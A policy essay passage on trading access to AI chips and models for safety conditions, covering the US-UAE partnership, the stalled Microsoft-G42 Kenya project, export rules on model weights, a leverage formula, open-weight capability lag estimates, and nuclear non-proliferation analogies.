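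The governments made their own agreement, the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, in May 2025. G42 will build a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt, and run it with American companies, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025). The US Department of Commerce announced that both countries would tighten checks on users and that the campus's computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers" (the largest cloud companies) "and approved cloud service providers". The UAE must also invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own, and bring its national security rules closer to those of the US, according to the White House statement in KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

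The best-known number, 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, comes from unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, not from the published terms. MEED's *US and UAE agree 5GW artificial intelligence campus* notes that the White House and State Department did not say which chips the campus would use.

About a year passed before the Emirati ambassador confirmed, in May 2026, that a first batch of advanced chips had arrived. In July the US made further deliveries much easier. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies can receive advanced chips without a licence. Other companies in the UAE still need a licence or the US Commerce Department's approval. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and to keep it they must become American companies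 or apply again.

Most of the campus is still a plan. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* promises the first 500 megawatts in 2026, while EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported in late October that 200 megawatts, or 4% of the total, would start operating that year. Hancock (2026) writes in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that trouble at Nvidia could complicate the rest.

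### Who checks that the UAE keeps its promises

Commerce Department export control staff stationed in the UAE work with local authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American technology. The 2025 framework also provides for a joint working group to assess progress. Microsoft says that it and G42 have built a compliance system, based on auditing standards, for the Assurance Agreement. Microsoft doesn't name an outside inspector or a penalty for breaking the rules in either of its accounts. It has a reason to be strict because its future licences depend on good security. But Microsoft also owns part of G42 and sells cloud services to the company, so it would lose money if it found a serious breach.

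G42 is testing a more ambitious system, the Common Operating Picture. According to the embassy, the system uses cryptography to track every job on a cluster of chips and lets American partners verify in real time that only authorised customers are using the cluster. If it works as described, it would catch far more than an annual audit. However, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, calls it "a voluntary framework", which suggests that G42 could stop using it. The system is also meant to identify who uses the chips, so an approved customer could still use them to write malware.

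Under the July rule, officials no longer review a licence application before each approved company gets its chips. The department expects about 50 fewer applications a year. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argues that the new status will strengthen AI security, but his company is one of the main beneficiaries (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). A Chinese-owned company still needs a licence to receive the chips at an Emirati address, according to an article on Mondaq.

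### How US export law treated closed and published weights

The UAE would have faced stricter terms under the Biden administration's January 2025 "diffusion rule". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any user in any country. Officials would consider the sensitivity of the destination, the amount of computing power or the capability of the model, and the security measures the recipient had accepted. The rule capped chip imports for a second tier of countries that included the UAE, India and Switzerland, according to The National (2025).

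According to an article in the National Law Review, the rule could also cover weights that a foreign company had trained abroad on American chips. If G42 had trained a leading model in Abu Dhabi, it might have needed the US government's permission to send the closed weights to a partner in Kenya, but it would not have needed permission to publish the same weights for everyone.

This exemption also affected closed models. To determine whether its closed model needed a licence, a company had to compare it with open-weight models that were already public. The rationale was that there is little point in restricting a closed model if a foreign buyer can download something just as good. Every strong open release would therefore have reduced the number of closed models subject to the US rule, even if the release came from a Chinese company.

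The Trump administration withdrew the rule before companies had to comply, so nobody found out how well its conditions on weights would have worked. The worldwide licence requirement for chips is still in the regulations, but the department enforces it only for certain destinations and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in certain countries, including China.

### How a supplier could enforce each condition

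A supplier can also hand over weights privately, for example to a national laboratory that signs a contract not to share them. The table compares this with supplying chips and hosting a model. It covers conditions that a deal could include, whether or not the UAE agreements do. The last column shows what remains of each condition if the developer publishes the weights.

| Condition | Chips in the recipient's data centre | Hosted model | Privately transferred weights | After public release |
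|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Checks on users** | The data-centre operator checks its customers | The provider checks customers before opening accounts | The recipient checks its own users | Hosting companies can check customers; nobody checks people who download |
| **Logging** | The operator records who runs which jobs | The provider records every request | The recipient keeps logs and could alter them | Only where a user or host chooses to, or national law requires it |
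| **Usage limits** | Export licences cap the number of chips; the operator caps each customer's share | The provider sets caps and filters | The contract sets limits, but the recipient's engineers could remove them | Licence terms that the developer can rarely enforce |
| **Ban on onward transfer** | Export law, backed by counts of the chips | The provider keeps the weights and can close accounts that resell access | Contract and export law, but one leaked copy defeats both | None, since anyone can get the file |
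| **Physical and cyber security** | The operator guards the building and network; auditors test them | The provider protects its own servers | The recipient must protect every copy | Users can protect their own systems, but the weights are no longer secret |
| **Inspection** | Inspectors count chips and examine customer records | Auditors examine the provider's systems | Inspectors can examine known machines but cannot rule out a hidden copy | Anyone can study the weights; nobody can visit every user |
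| **Incident reporting** | The operator reports thefts and misuse | The provider can detect many incidents itself | The supplier relies on the recipient to report | Voluntary, or a duty under national law |
| **Updates** | The chip maker supplies new software, which the operator installs | The provider updates the model for everyone | The supplier sends a new version and asks the recipient to delete the old one | The developer can publish a fix, but users can ignore it |
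| **Suspension for breach** | The supplier stops deliveries and support, but installed chips usually keep working | The provider cuts off access at once | The supplier can demand deletion but cannot confirm it | Nobody can recall the file; the developer can only withhold the next version |

Hosting gives the supplier the most control in nearly every row, including the power to cut off users, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Conditions on chips are weaker but still practical, because inspectors can count chips much as they count containers of nuclear material, and a stolen server leaves an empty space in the rack. Counting would not reveal that someone had copied a weight file, because the original would still be there.

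Private transfer is therefore the riskiest option for a supplier that wants to keep a model contained. The supplier could encrypt the weights so that they run only on machines with a key it controls. That would restore much of the supplier's power, but the recipient would lose the main advantage of having its own copy.

Public release removes the supplier's conditions but still allows some regulation. Very few people can run a model as large as Kimi K3 themselves, so a government could require the companies that host it to check customers and keep logs. That requirement wouldn't affect a criminal group with its own servers or a host in a country without such a law.

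### Whether the conditions made AI safer

The US won a substantial concession from the UAE when G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and investments to improve its access to American technology. This supports the argument that states will accept restrictions in return for something they want. But the UAE most wanted chips, which can't be downloaded as open models can, and it could already get Chinese open models for free.

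Some of the conditions could plausibly make AI safer. Good security at the Abu Dhabi campus would make it harder to steal a dangerous model from its servers, and identity checks could stop a criminal group from renting thousands of chips under a false name. In its accounts, Microsoft also mentions "responsible AI" but doesn't specify which tests a model has to pass before G42 can offer it to customers.

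Many of the other terms have little to do with safety. The UAE has to pay for data centres in the US, G42 has to move its systems to Microsoft's cloud, and American companies get most of the privileged access to the new campus. The Commerce Department justified the July rule partly by citing more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the US and the UAE's "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, neither of which shows that the UAE will be careful with AI. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* treats the chips as a reward for the UAE's help in the war. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the change also creates revenue opportunities for American technology companies.

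A proper test of the conditions would count the violations inspectors found and record what happened next. The Commerce Department's rule, the embassy and Microsoft give no such figures. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the UAE has an excellent record or the checks are too weak to find problems.

### What Microsoft and G42 offered Kenya

Poorer states have much less to bargain with. In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced an initial $1 billion package for Kenya. The main project was a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria that would run Azure for East Africa. According to G42, the package also included digital training for all government employees, better internet connections and an open-source language model in Swahili and English.

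That is roughly $18 per person in Kenya. Microsoft's planned spending in the UAE from 2023 to 2029 is $15.2 billion, or about $1,400 per person.

Kenya's commitments would mainly help create a market for cloud services. It would adopt a "cloud-first" policy to encourage public bodies to move their data and computing to the cloud. It would also create a "trusted data zone", where data from other countries could stay under those countries' laws. The announcement included no requirement for Kenya to test models or stop dangerous ones from spreading.

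The developers had not broken ground by September 2025, and they missed their May 2026 opening target. Kenya's Treasury had not approved the project, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). Ruto blamed a lack of electricity, saying that the centre needed 1,000 megawatts, a third of Kenya's capacity, and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country". A data centre of that size would cost more than the $1 billion budget, so he was probably describing the site after expansion.

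Money was another obstacle. Microsoft and G42 wanted Kenya's government to commit to paying for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and talks broke down when it couldn't guarantee as much as Microsoft requested, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that Kenyan businesses would not buy enough capacity to justify the data center and that lenders increasingly want guaranteed income from projects in riskier places.

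Such a guarantee can easily exceed what a government needs. Suppose Kenya had promised $10 million a year. At Kimi K3's list price, the same money would pay for more than 230 helpdesks that each answer 10,000 questions a day.

US concerns about the Emirati company G42's links with China also delayed clearance for the Kenyan project's chips, according to Khusoko, a business site in Kenya.

A Kenyan official, John Tanui, insisted in May 2026 that the project was "not failed or withdrawn" (Jaiswal, 2026), and the companies may still build something smaller. In September, *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) still described it as Microsoft's most stalled African project. Microsoft had meanwhile announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa, where private companies already buy more cloud services.

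A Kenyan charity could download and adapt Llama without a purchase guarantee, a Treasury decision or an American security review, though open weights would not have given Kenya a data centre either. The Swahili and English model was the part of the package that depended least on the Olkaria data centre, because G42 was training it in the US and anyone could run the published weights on rented machines.

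### When conditions become coercion

The UAE agreements mix security rules with demands that serve American strategy and business, so they raise the concern Dennis and colleagues described about pressure on recipients.

Some conditions, such as guards and identity checks at a data centre, clearly reduce a risk that the transfer itself creates. The demand that G42 drop Chinese suppliers is harder to classify, because it may reduce the risk of theft but also protects American companies from competition. Military help against Iran has nothing to do with the risks of running AI chips in Abu Dhabi.

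The Emirati government does not say it was coerced. Its ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, says the country is "all in on American tech" and is not hedging. The UAE could also have refused the deal in 2024 and been no worse off than before, so the deal looks more like a hard bargain than a threat.

Refusing will be more disruptive in 2027, because G42 will have moved essential systems to Azure and the UAE's largest bank has agreed to move its data centre there. When the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire in April, American officials can renew them, refuse or ask for something new. The July rule requires officials to consider each applicant's record of compliance, but also US "foreign policy interests", which could include almost anything, so G42 could follow every security rule and still lose its approval over an unrelated dispute.

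The UAE could resist that kind of pressure to some extent, because American companies want its money and electricity. Kenya would have had much less leverage if it had moved its public services to the Olkaria data centre and then faced a new demand. Poorer states most need contracts that protect them from arbitrary suspension, but they are also the least able to insist on them.

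## Proposals to trade AI access for restraint, and what open weights do to them

The US-UAE agreements grew out of export controls, and many of their terms serve American business. Researchers have also designed bargains from scratch, in which states would get access to advanced AI in return for developing or using it more cautiously. Most of these designs were written before open models came close to the best closed ones, so they give little guidance on what to offer a country that can download a strong model for free.

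### Four proposed bargains

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, propose a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI and supply it to countries the market serves badly. They model it partly on Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for low-income countries. The Collaborative would mainly promote development, but they also suggest, more speculatively, offering membership to countries that agree to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. They would restrict the movement of the Collaborative's own weights and might exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes, but they don't discuss open-weight release as such.

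Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a larger system in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the countries that make advanced AI chips would sell large quantities only to states whose AI rules an international agency had certified. The US and its allies would also train frontier models together. Participating countries could use these models through an API, or licensed companies and agencies could hold the weights under monitoring meant to stop them from copying the models or training them for dangerous purposes.

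Belfield expects rising costs to shut open-source groups out of frontier training, but he doesn't consider what would happen if a well-funded company published its model. Well-funded companies such as Moonshot published the strongest open models of 2026. He leaves for further research the question of what poorer countries could bargain with.

Michel Justen's essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* has the longest list of things the US could offer, including money, monitored access to private models, military protection and a say in how companies test AI. In return, allies might promise to stop weaponised AI from spreading, and competitors might promise to halt certain high-risk projects and not to steal American weights. Justen treats giving away frontier weights as "power-sharing", because it could change the balance of power between giver and recipient, and he doesn't include unmonitored access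 to the best models in his list. The US would give up less by offering access to models one to three generations old.

The newest of the four proposals, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, combines redistribution of AI's economic gains, transfer of technology and skills, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It is designed for developing countries and sets out what they need before they can benefit. The framework is more of a package than a trade, since it is meant to both widen access and keep it safe. Its abstract doesn't mention open weights. Open release would leave the sharing of money and skills intact, but nobody could apply the non-proliferation part to a model that was already public.

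Some proposals promise recipients much less. A draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train AI, but it commits states only to "collaborate in good-faith" on benefits. A poorer country would therefore accept a firm limit in return for a commitment it could not enforce. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends "controlled cross-border flows" of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries, citing the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's patent and copyright agreement.

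### How much restraint access can buy

A short formula describes what these bargains depend on. Leverage, L, is the cost of the most demanding conditions a state would accept rather than fall back on its outside option:

L = pF + S − O

Here F is the value of frontier access, p is the chance that the access lasts, S is the value of other goods in the deal, such as computing power, and O is the value of what the state can get without the deal, after running costs. If the conditions reduce the deal's value to the state by C, signing is worth pF + S − C. The state signs only if this is at least O, so C cannot exceed L.

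The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose access to a frontier model is worth 100 to a state, has a 90% chance of lasting, and comes with nothing else. A state with no alternative would give up as much as 90 to meet the supplier's conditions. If it could download a free model worth 80, it would give up at most 10. A free model worth 20% less than the frontier model therefore removes almost nine-tenths of the supplier's leverage. If the supplier adds chips worth 30, its leverage rises to 40.

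The probability p that access lasts also matters. Justen points out that a promise needs more credibility when the giver can easily take the benefit back, as with an API. After the June 2026 shutdown, a cautious government might put p at 0.7. Frontier access would then be worth 70 to it, less than the free model, and the supplier would have to pay the government 10 just to get it to sign.

However, the formula treats signing and downloading as alternatives, and a state can often do both. If it loses its frontier access, it can switch to the open model, so signing is worth pF + (1 − p)O + S before the cost of the conditions. Leverage becomes

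L = p(F − O) + S.

With the same numbers and no chips, this gives 18 instead of 10 at p = 0.9, and 14 instead of −10 at p = 0.7. The original formula fits better if the bargain requires members to give up open models, or if their public services cannot switch quickly. Under either formula, a good free model removes most of the leverage.

The effect is smaller for a state that struggles to run the model. If the free model is worth 80 but hardware and staff cost 50, the outside option is worth 30, and the original formula gives leverage of 60. Cheap hosting narrows this difference. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites one developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

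Offering access therefore secures the most restraint from the poorest countries. Their restraint may matter even though they don't train frontier models. Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue in *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* that some countries in the Global South have people who could fine-tune open models into something highly capable and misaligned. If so, open release makes restraint valuable from more countries, but it also removes access as an obvious incentive to offer them.

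### How far open models trail closed ones

The difference between F and O depends on how good open models are, which researchers usually express as a lag in months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time between the date any closed model first scored at least as high as an open model and the open model's release. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index in June 2026, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

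Even a short lag between open and closed models can mean a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks the lag in its series *Open-weight models*, put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on its capabilities index. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

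Other estimates rely on narrower tests or on experience. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and ranked them by how long a human would need for the tasks they could complete. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) reports a rule of thumb among physicists that open models are clearly less useful for theoretical work.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
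|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| The Decoder on Lyptus Research, spring 2026 | Hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| CAISI on GLM-5.2, 2026 | General ability; hacking | About 6 months; about 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks; long simulated attacks | 4 months; just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
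| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, October 2026 | Theoretical physics | 6–12 months |

CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with particular closed models, so its row simply counts the months between their releases.

A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is about six months, with a range of roughly four months to a year depending on the task. The most recent test results are near six or seven months, but they cover only hacking and visual reasoning, and the last general figure in the table predates Kimi K3. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's margins of error for Kimi K2.6, the best open model in its May data, overlap with those for GPT-5.5.

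It is hard to tell from these figures whether the gap is growing, because each group uses different tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* found no visible tendency for closed models to increase their lead.

For some work, the best open models nearly match the best closed ones. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) tested models on the steps involved in detecting cyberattacks, and at every step the best open and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. A security team would lose very little by using the best open model for each step, but it could do noticeably worse with an average one. The median score for writing a search query was 0.57 for open models and 0.71 for closed ones.

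These lags undermine Justen's offer of closed models from the previous generation. If a generation lasts one to two years, as Belfield expected, such a model will usually be weaker than the best free one. The offer would still be attractive if American companies kept their strongest models secret for long enough.

### Why a few months can still matter

A six-month lag makes little difference to a ministry that wants to translate leaflets, but it matters more for hacking, where ability has been growing fast. Lyptus found that since 2024 the length of hacking task that the best models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months, which is also the lag it measured for open models. So an open model can typically manage attacks only about half as long as the best closed model can. If breaking into a bank takes more steps than the open model can sustain, the model can't yet do it.

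Frontier capabilities can also rise suddenly. UK AISI reports that two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking it had ever seen. It cautions that the lag it measured between closed and open models doesn't predict whether open models will match these advances.

Defenders can use the delay only if they act in time. In Commey's model, selected defenders who get a new model early have a real head start only if they finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and release comes after τ years, the chance of success is

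μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

Commey assumes λ = 0.95. A well-staffed agency that needs six months on average (μ = 2) would have a 42% chance if the model became public after four months, 52% after six months and 64% after a year. An agency that needs two years on average would have only an 18% chance with a six-month delay.

Early access for defenders may therefore be the most valuable thing a supplier can still offer. Ho and colleagues suggest using the Collaborative's models to fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure and to give experts a head start on new threats. Open developers may catch up with each model, but the supplier can offer another head start with every new one. But countries without enough security staff would concede little for early access, so a serious offer to them would have to include people who could do the work.

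### How distillation narrows the gap

An open developer can catch up faster by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs, as AI Singapore did with one of Alibaba's free models. Someone with only API access to a closed model usually gets its answers without the full set of probabilities behind them. They therefore learn less from each answer, but they can collect a great many. Ho and colleagues warned in 2023 that people with access to a model's outputs might be able to clone it.

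In an access bargain, the supplier can weaken its own position by providing access. Every country that joins adds accounts through which someone could collect the model's answers. If an open developer trains on those answers and publishes the resulting model, everyone has a better alternative to the bargain, including states that refused to sign.

In Commey's model, the yearly rates of independent routes to a substitute add up, so a second route shortens the average wait. If ordinary competition would produce an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.5 a year, the average wait is two years. Adding distillation at the same rate cuts it to one year. These rates are invented, and real routes are not fully independent, since a developer that distils is usually also doing its own research.

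Suppliers can hinder distillation by limiting what users see and closing suspicious accounts. But Ho and colleagues note that companies' restrictions against imitation can also prevent socially valuable uses, so a supplier keeps its model scarce partly by making access to it less valuable. Nobody has settled how much distillation has already contributed, and Moonshot and the White House disagree about its role in Kimi K3. A distilled model usually remains weaker than its teacher, so distillation is more likely to shorten the lag than to end it.

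### Whether bargains can move to chips

A supplier that can no longer trade access to models for restraint could instead trade access to the chips they run on. Chips are expensive, nobody can download them, and only a handful of companies can make them. Belfield points out that they are also hard to stockpile, because newer chips soon make them uncompetitive for frontier work, so a buyer needs the supplier again every few years.

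Open weights can make chips more valuable. Suppose a country with little hardware can get 20 units of value from small or rented models, and enough chips to run a large open-weight model nationwide would raise that to 80. The country would gain 60 units from the chips, so a supplier could ask for conditions that take away up to that much value, without offering access to a frontier model. The UAE's agreements suggest that trading chips for conditions can work.

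A bargain over computing power will reach fewer countries than a bargain over models would. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those have the chips needed for AI. Kenya's stalled Olkaria project shows that a country may be unable to accept a data centre even when a supplier wants to build one.

Control over chips also gives less leverage over any given level of AI ability as time passes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 between November 2022 and October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A chip agreement could influence who trains new frontier models and who serves millions of people, but it could do little about one person at home running a model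 as capable as last year's best. Smuggling weakens this leverage further. American prosecutors broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months.

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Santana Gomes proposes a different use of hardware, with chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing and limit large unapproved jobs, and an international body to oversee them. Such chips could impose some conditions even on people running open models. Belfield also discusses chips that slow down or stop unless another party regularly gives permission. The formula counts S in full because the buyer keeps the chips whatever happens, but the buyer should discount chips that a supplier could switch off, just as it discounts API access.

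### Rival suppliers and other reasons to join

A rival's closed model can weaken a supplier's leverage just as an open model does. Suppose there are no open models, and frontier access is again worth 90 after allowing for the chance of losing it. A rival offers access worth 80, with conditions that reduce its value to the state by 20. The state's outside option is then worth 60, so the first supplier's leverage is 30. If the rival drops its conditions, that leverage falls to 10, the same as with a free open model worth 80.

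America's allies might also have an alternative. Belfield describes a possible project without the US that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He considers it a second-best option for them, partly because the East Asian allies depend on American defence, but thinks the possibility could help them get better terms.

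Critics of open weights can accept all this and still object. If models stay closed, two or three governments could agree to ask for the same minimum safety conditions in exchange for access, and could restore that agreement if one of them broke it. A single developer can permanently undo the agreement by releasing open weights. The strength of this objection depends on how likely such an agreement is, and it looks unlikely while the US and China compete for partners.

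States also accept rules for reasons unrelated to getting a model. Ho and colleagues give the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Many non-member states adopt its standards because they consider them in their own interest. A country worried about AI fraud might adopt testing rules for the same reason. If the rules cost it 15 but prevent 8 worth of harm at home, their net cost is 7, and a supplier with leverage of only 10 could get it to agree.

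Ho and colleagues also describe a trade penalty. Countries can ban flights from places that lack certification from the UN's aviation agency, and they could similarly refuse AI products from countries without certified safety rules. Open weights wouldn't weaken this penalty, because it restricts access to customers rather than to models. It would matter to an Indian software exporter, but hardly at all to a ministry in Malawi that uses a free model in its own clinics.

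So safety agreements are still possible with open weights. Open weights do the most damage to agreements in which a state dislikes the commitment and signs only to get a model. These include some of the most demanding agreements, such as those that require giving up a military project.

### Whether a bargain built on scarcity is fair

The formula also helps show where the fairness objection applies. A supplier can gain leverage by offering better or more reliable access or adding other goods, all of which benefit the recipient, or by making sure that the recipient has no good alternative, which leaves the recipient worse off. In the first example, a state with a free model worth 80 would never sign a deal that left it with less than 80. Without the free model, it might accept conditions with a burden of 89 for a net gain of 1.

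Belfield acknowledges that critics could attack his chip agreement, like the non-proliferation treaty, for arrogantly dividing states into those allowed a dangerous capability and those denied it. Gomes argues that restricting open models would deepen poorer countries' dependence on foreign infrastructure. Wiaterek and Snoeij, who also worked on the Oxford framework, stress that countries develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power. A poor state may therefore sign more because it lacks alternatives than because it approves of the terms. And if people are entitled to a share of AI's benefits, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue, it is odd to demand concessions in return for that share.

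These bargains can also reward the wrong states. Justen warns that if the US offers countries benefits for slowing their AI programmes, some may speed them up first to gain bargaining power. A country with no AI programme has nothing to slow down, so it may get nothing, although its people may need the benefits most.

The best defence is that people in poor countries would also be safer if dangerous AI spread less. A free model worth 80 is a bad exchange if its release leads to attacks on the hospitals that use it, and a fair-minded government might prefer to have the lost commitments back. But this defence applies only to models dangerous enough to withhold anyway. It gives a supplier no reason to withhold a safe, useful model just to keep other countries willing to bargain.

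## Nuclear technology and genetic data as tests of whether free release fulfils a duty to share

Several proposed AI bargains borrow from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and kept a right to civilian nuclear technology. An AI treaty might include a similar right to peaceful use. If Kenya then asked China or the US to honour that right, could the leading state reply that its companies' models have been free to download for years, so it owes nothing more?

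Two older disputes help to show whether free release fulfils a duty to share. Starting in 1953, the US spread knowledge about reactors around the world, before any treaty required it to. More recently, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity have argued about whether providing genetic data in free databases already counts as sharing its benefits.

### Atoms for Peace and India's test

In 1946 the US proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed all nuclear work that could threaten world security. The plan failed (Shaker, 1980, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). By late 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so American secrecy had not kept nuclear weapons from spreading.

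In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology. Over the following years, the US trained foreign scientists and helped many countries build research reactors. At a conference in Geneva in 1955, it also published much of its reactor science, including a way to separate plutonium from used fuel. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states don't divert it to weapons, opened in 1957.

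India was among the countries that benefited. Canada helped India build a research reactor and the US supplied heavy water for the reactor, both in return for promises of peaceful use. On 18 May 1974, India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium it had separated from the reactor's fuel, and called the test peaceful. India had never joined the NPT, which bans its non-nuclear members from making any nuclear explosive, even for peaceful purposes.

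Canada stopped its nuclear cooperation with India, but it could not take back the reactor or what Indian engineers had learned, and nobody could unpublish the Geneva papers.

### What Article IV promises

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* opened for signature in July 1968, nearly 15 years after Eisenhower's speech. Article IV, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), protects members' "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy peacefully. It also commits every member to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Members "in a position to do so" must help others develop civilian uses, with consideration for the needs of developing areas.

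The American and Soviet drafts of August 1967 promised much less, mentioning only a right to take part in the exchange of information. If that wording had survived, the US could have argued quite convincingly that its publications since 1955 had already fulfilled most of the duty.

Nigeria and Italy both got the text changed. Nigeria objected that a right to take part in an exchange means little if nobody else has to take part, so the final version obliges members to "facilitate" it. Italy asked for a guaranteed supply of nuclear materials and equipment. Shaker, who was in the Egyptian delegation at the talks, explains that Italy had little fuel of its own and remembered its trouble getting German coal during the Second World War. It was building reactors that needed enriched uranium, which came mostly from the US, so free reactor designs would not have kept them running.

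Article IV doesn't specify how much anyone must give. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told senators that members would have to cooperate only as far as they were able, and that what they got in return might matter. Canada said the article did not mean unlimited gifts. In 1978 the US passed a law restricting exports of the most sensitive nuclear technology, which Shaker thought ran counter to Article IV. Nuclear Policy 101 (2021), a set of lectures, disputes the popular view that sharing technology is one of three equal pillars of the treaty. So even a recipient with a treaty right may have to keep bargaining over what it receives.

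The treaty also attaches conditions to some transfers. Under Article III, members without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. A supplier may not send them such material, or equipment specially designed to process, use or produce it, unless the material is under safeguards. Under these safeguards, a state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors use measurements, seals and cameras to check that none is missing.

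Article III's list does not include information. This makes sense for nuclear technology, because reading every paper from Geneva does not give anyone plutonium. But the treaty does restrict some information. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states to help other states make weapons "in any way", which would cover handing over a bomb design, and Article IV protects peaceful uses only if they conform with that ban.

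An AI treaty with the same structure could treat most published weights like the Geneva papers, as useful information that can be shared without inspections. But a model that could guide someone through a serious attack would be closer to a bomb design. Releasing it might breach the treaty's equivalent of Article I, even if a leading state cited the release as its contribution under the equivalent of Article IV.

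### Whether civilian nuclear aid spread weapons

India's test is a single case of civilian help contributing to a bomb. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, looked for a general pattern in more than 2,000 bilateral civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that looks harmless, such as training scientists. He concludes that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

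Other scholars disputed these findings, starting with replies from Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) in *Correspondence*. One difficulty is that a government that fears its neighbours may seek both civilian help and a bomb, in which case the two would occur together even if the help made no difference. Fuhrmann tries to account for this statistically, but researchers can't assign nuclear aid to countries at random.

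Nicholas Miller of Dartmouth College reached a more reassuring result in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that countries that had power reactors, or were building them, were not significantly more likely than other countries to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that did pursue them, those with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to succeed. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, though, so a moderate effect could be hard to detect.

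The two studies measure different things, so both could be right. A cooperation agreement may involve only a few trained physicists, whereas a power programme ties a country to foreign suppliers for decades. Miller accepts that such a programme makes building a bomb technically easier, but argues that it also creates political obstacles. Regular purchases and large reactors give foreign intelligence agencies more to watch, and a country that depends on imports has more to lose from sanctions.

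Neither obstacle would apply to someone who has downloaded a model, because they don't have to order fuel every year and nobody sees them use it. Miller's findings are therefore more encouraging about sharing AI through hosted models or regular chip deliveries than about open weights. Fuhrmann's are more worrying for open release, because training and know-how, like released weights, are hard to take back. But a nuclear weapons programme takes a government years and a lot of money, while misuse of AI may take one person and a rented server, so we can't estimate from either study how often misuse will happen.

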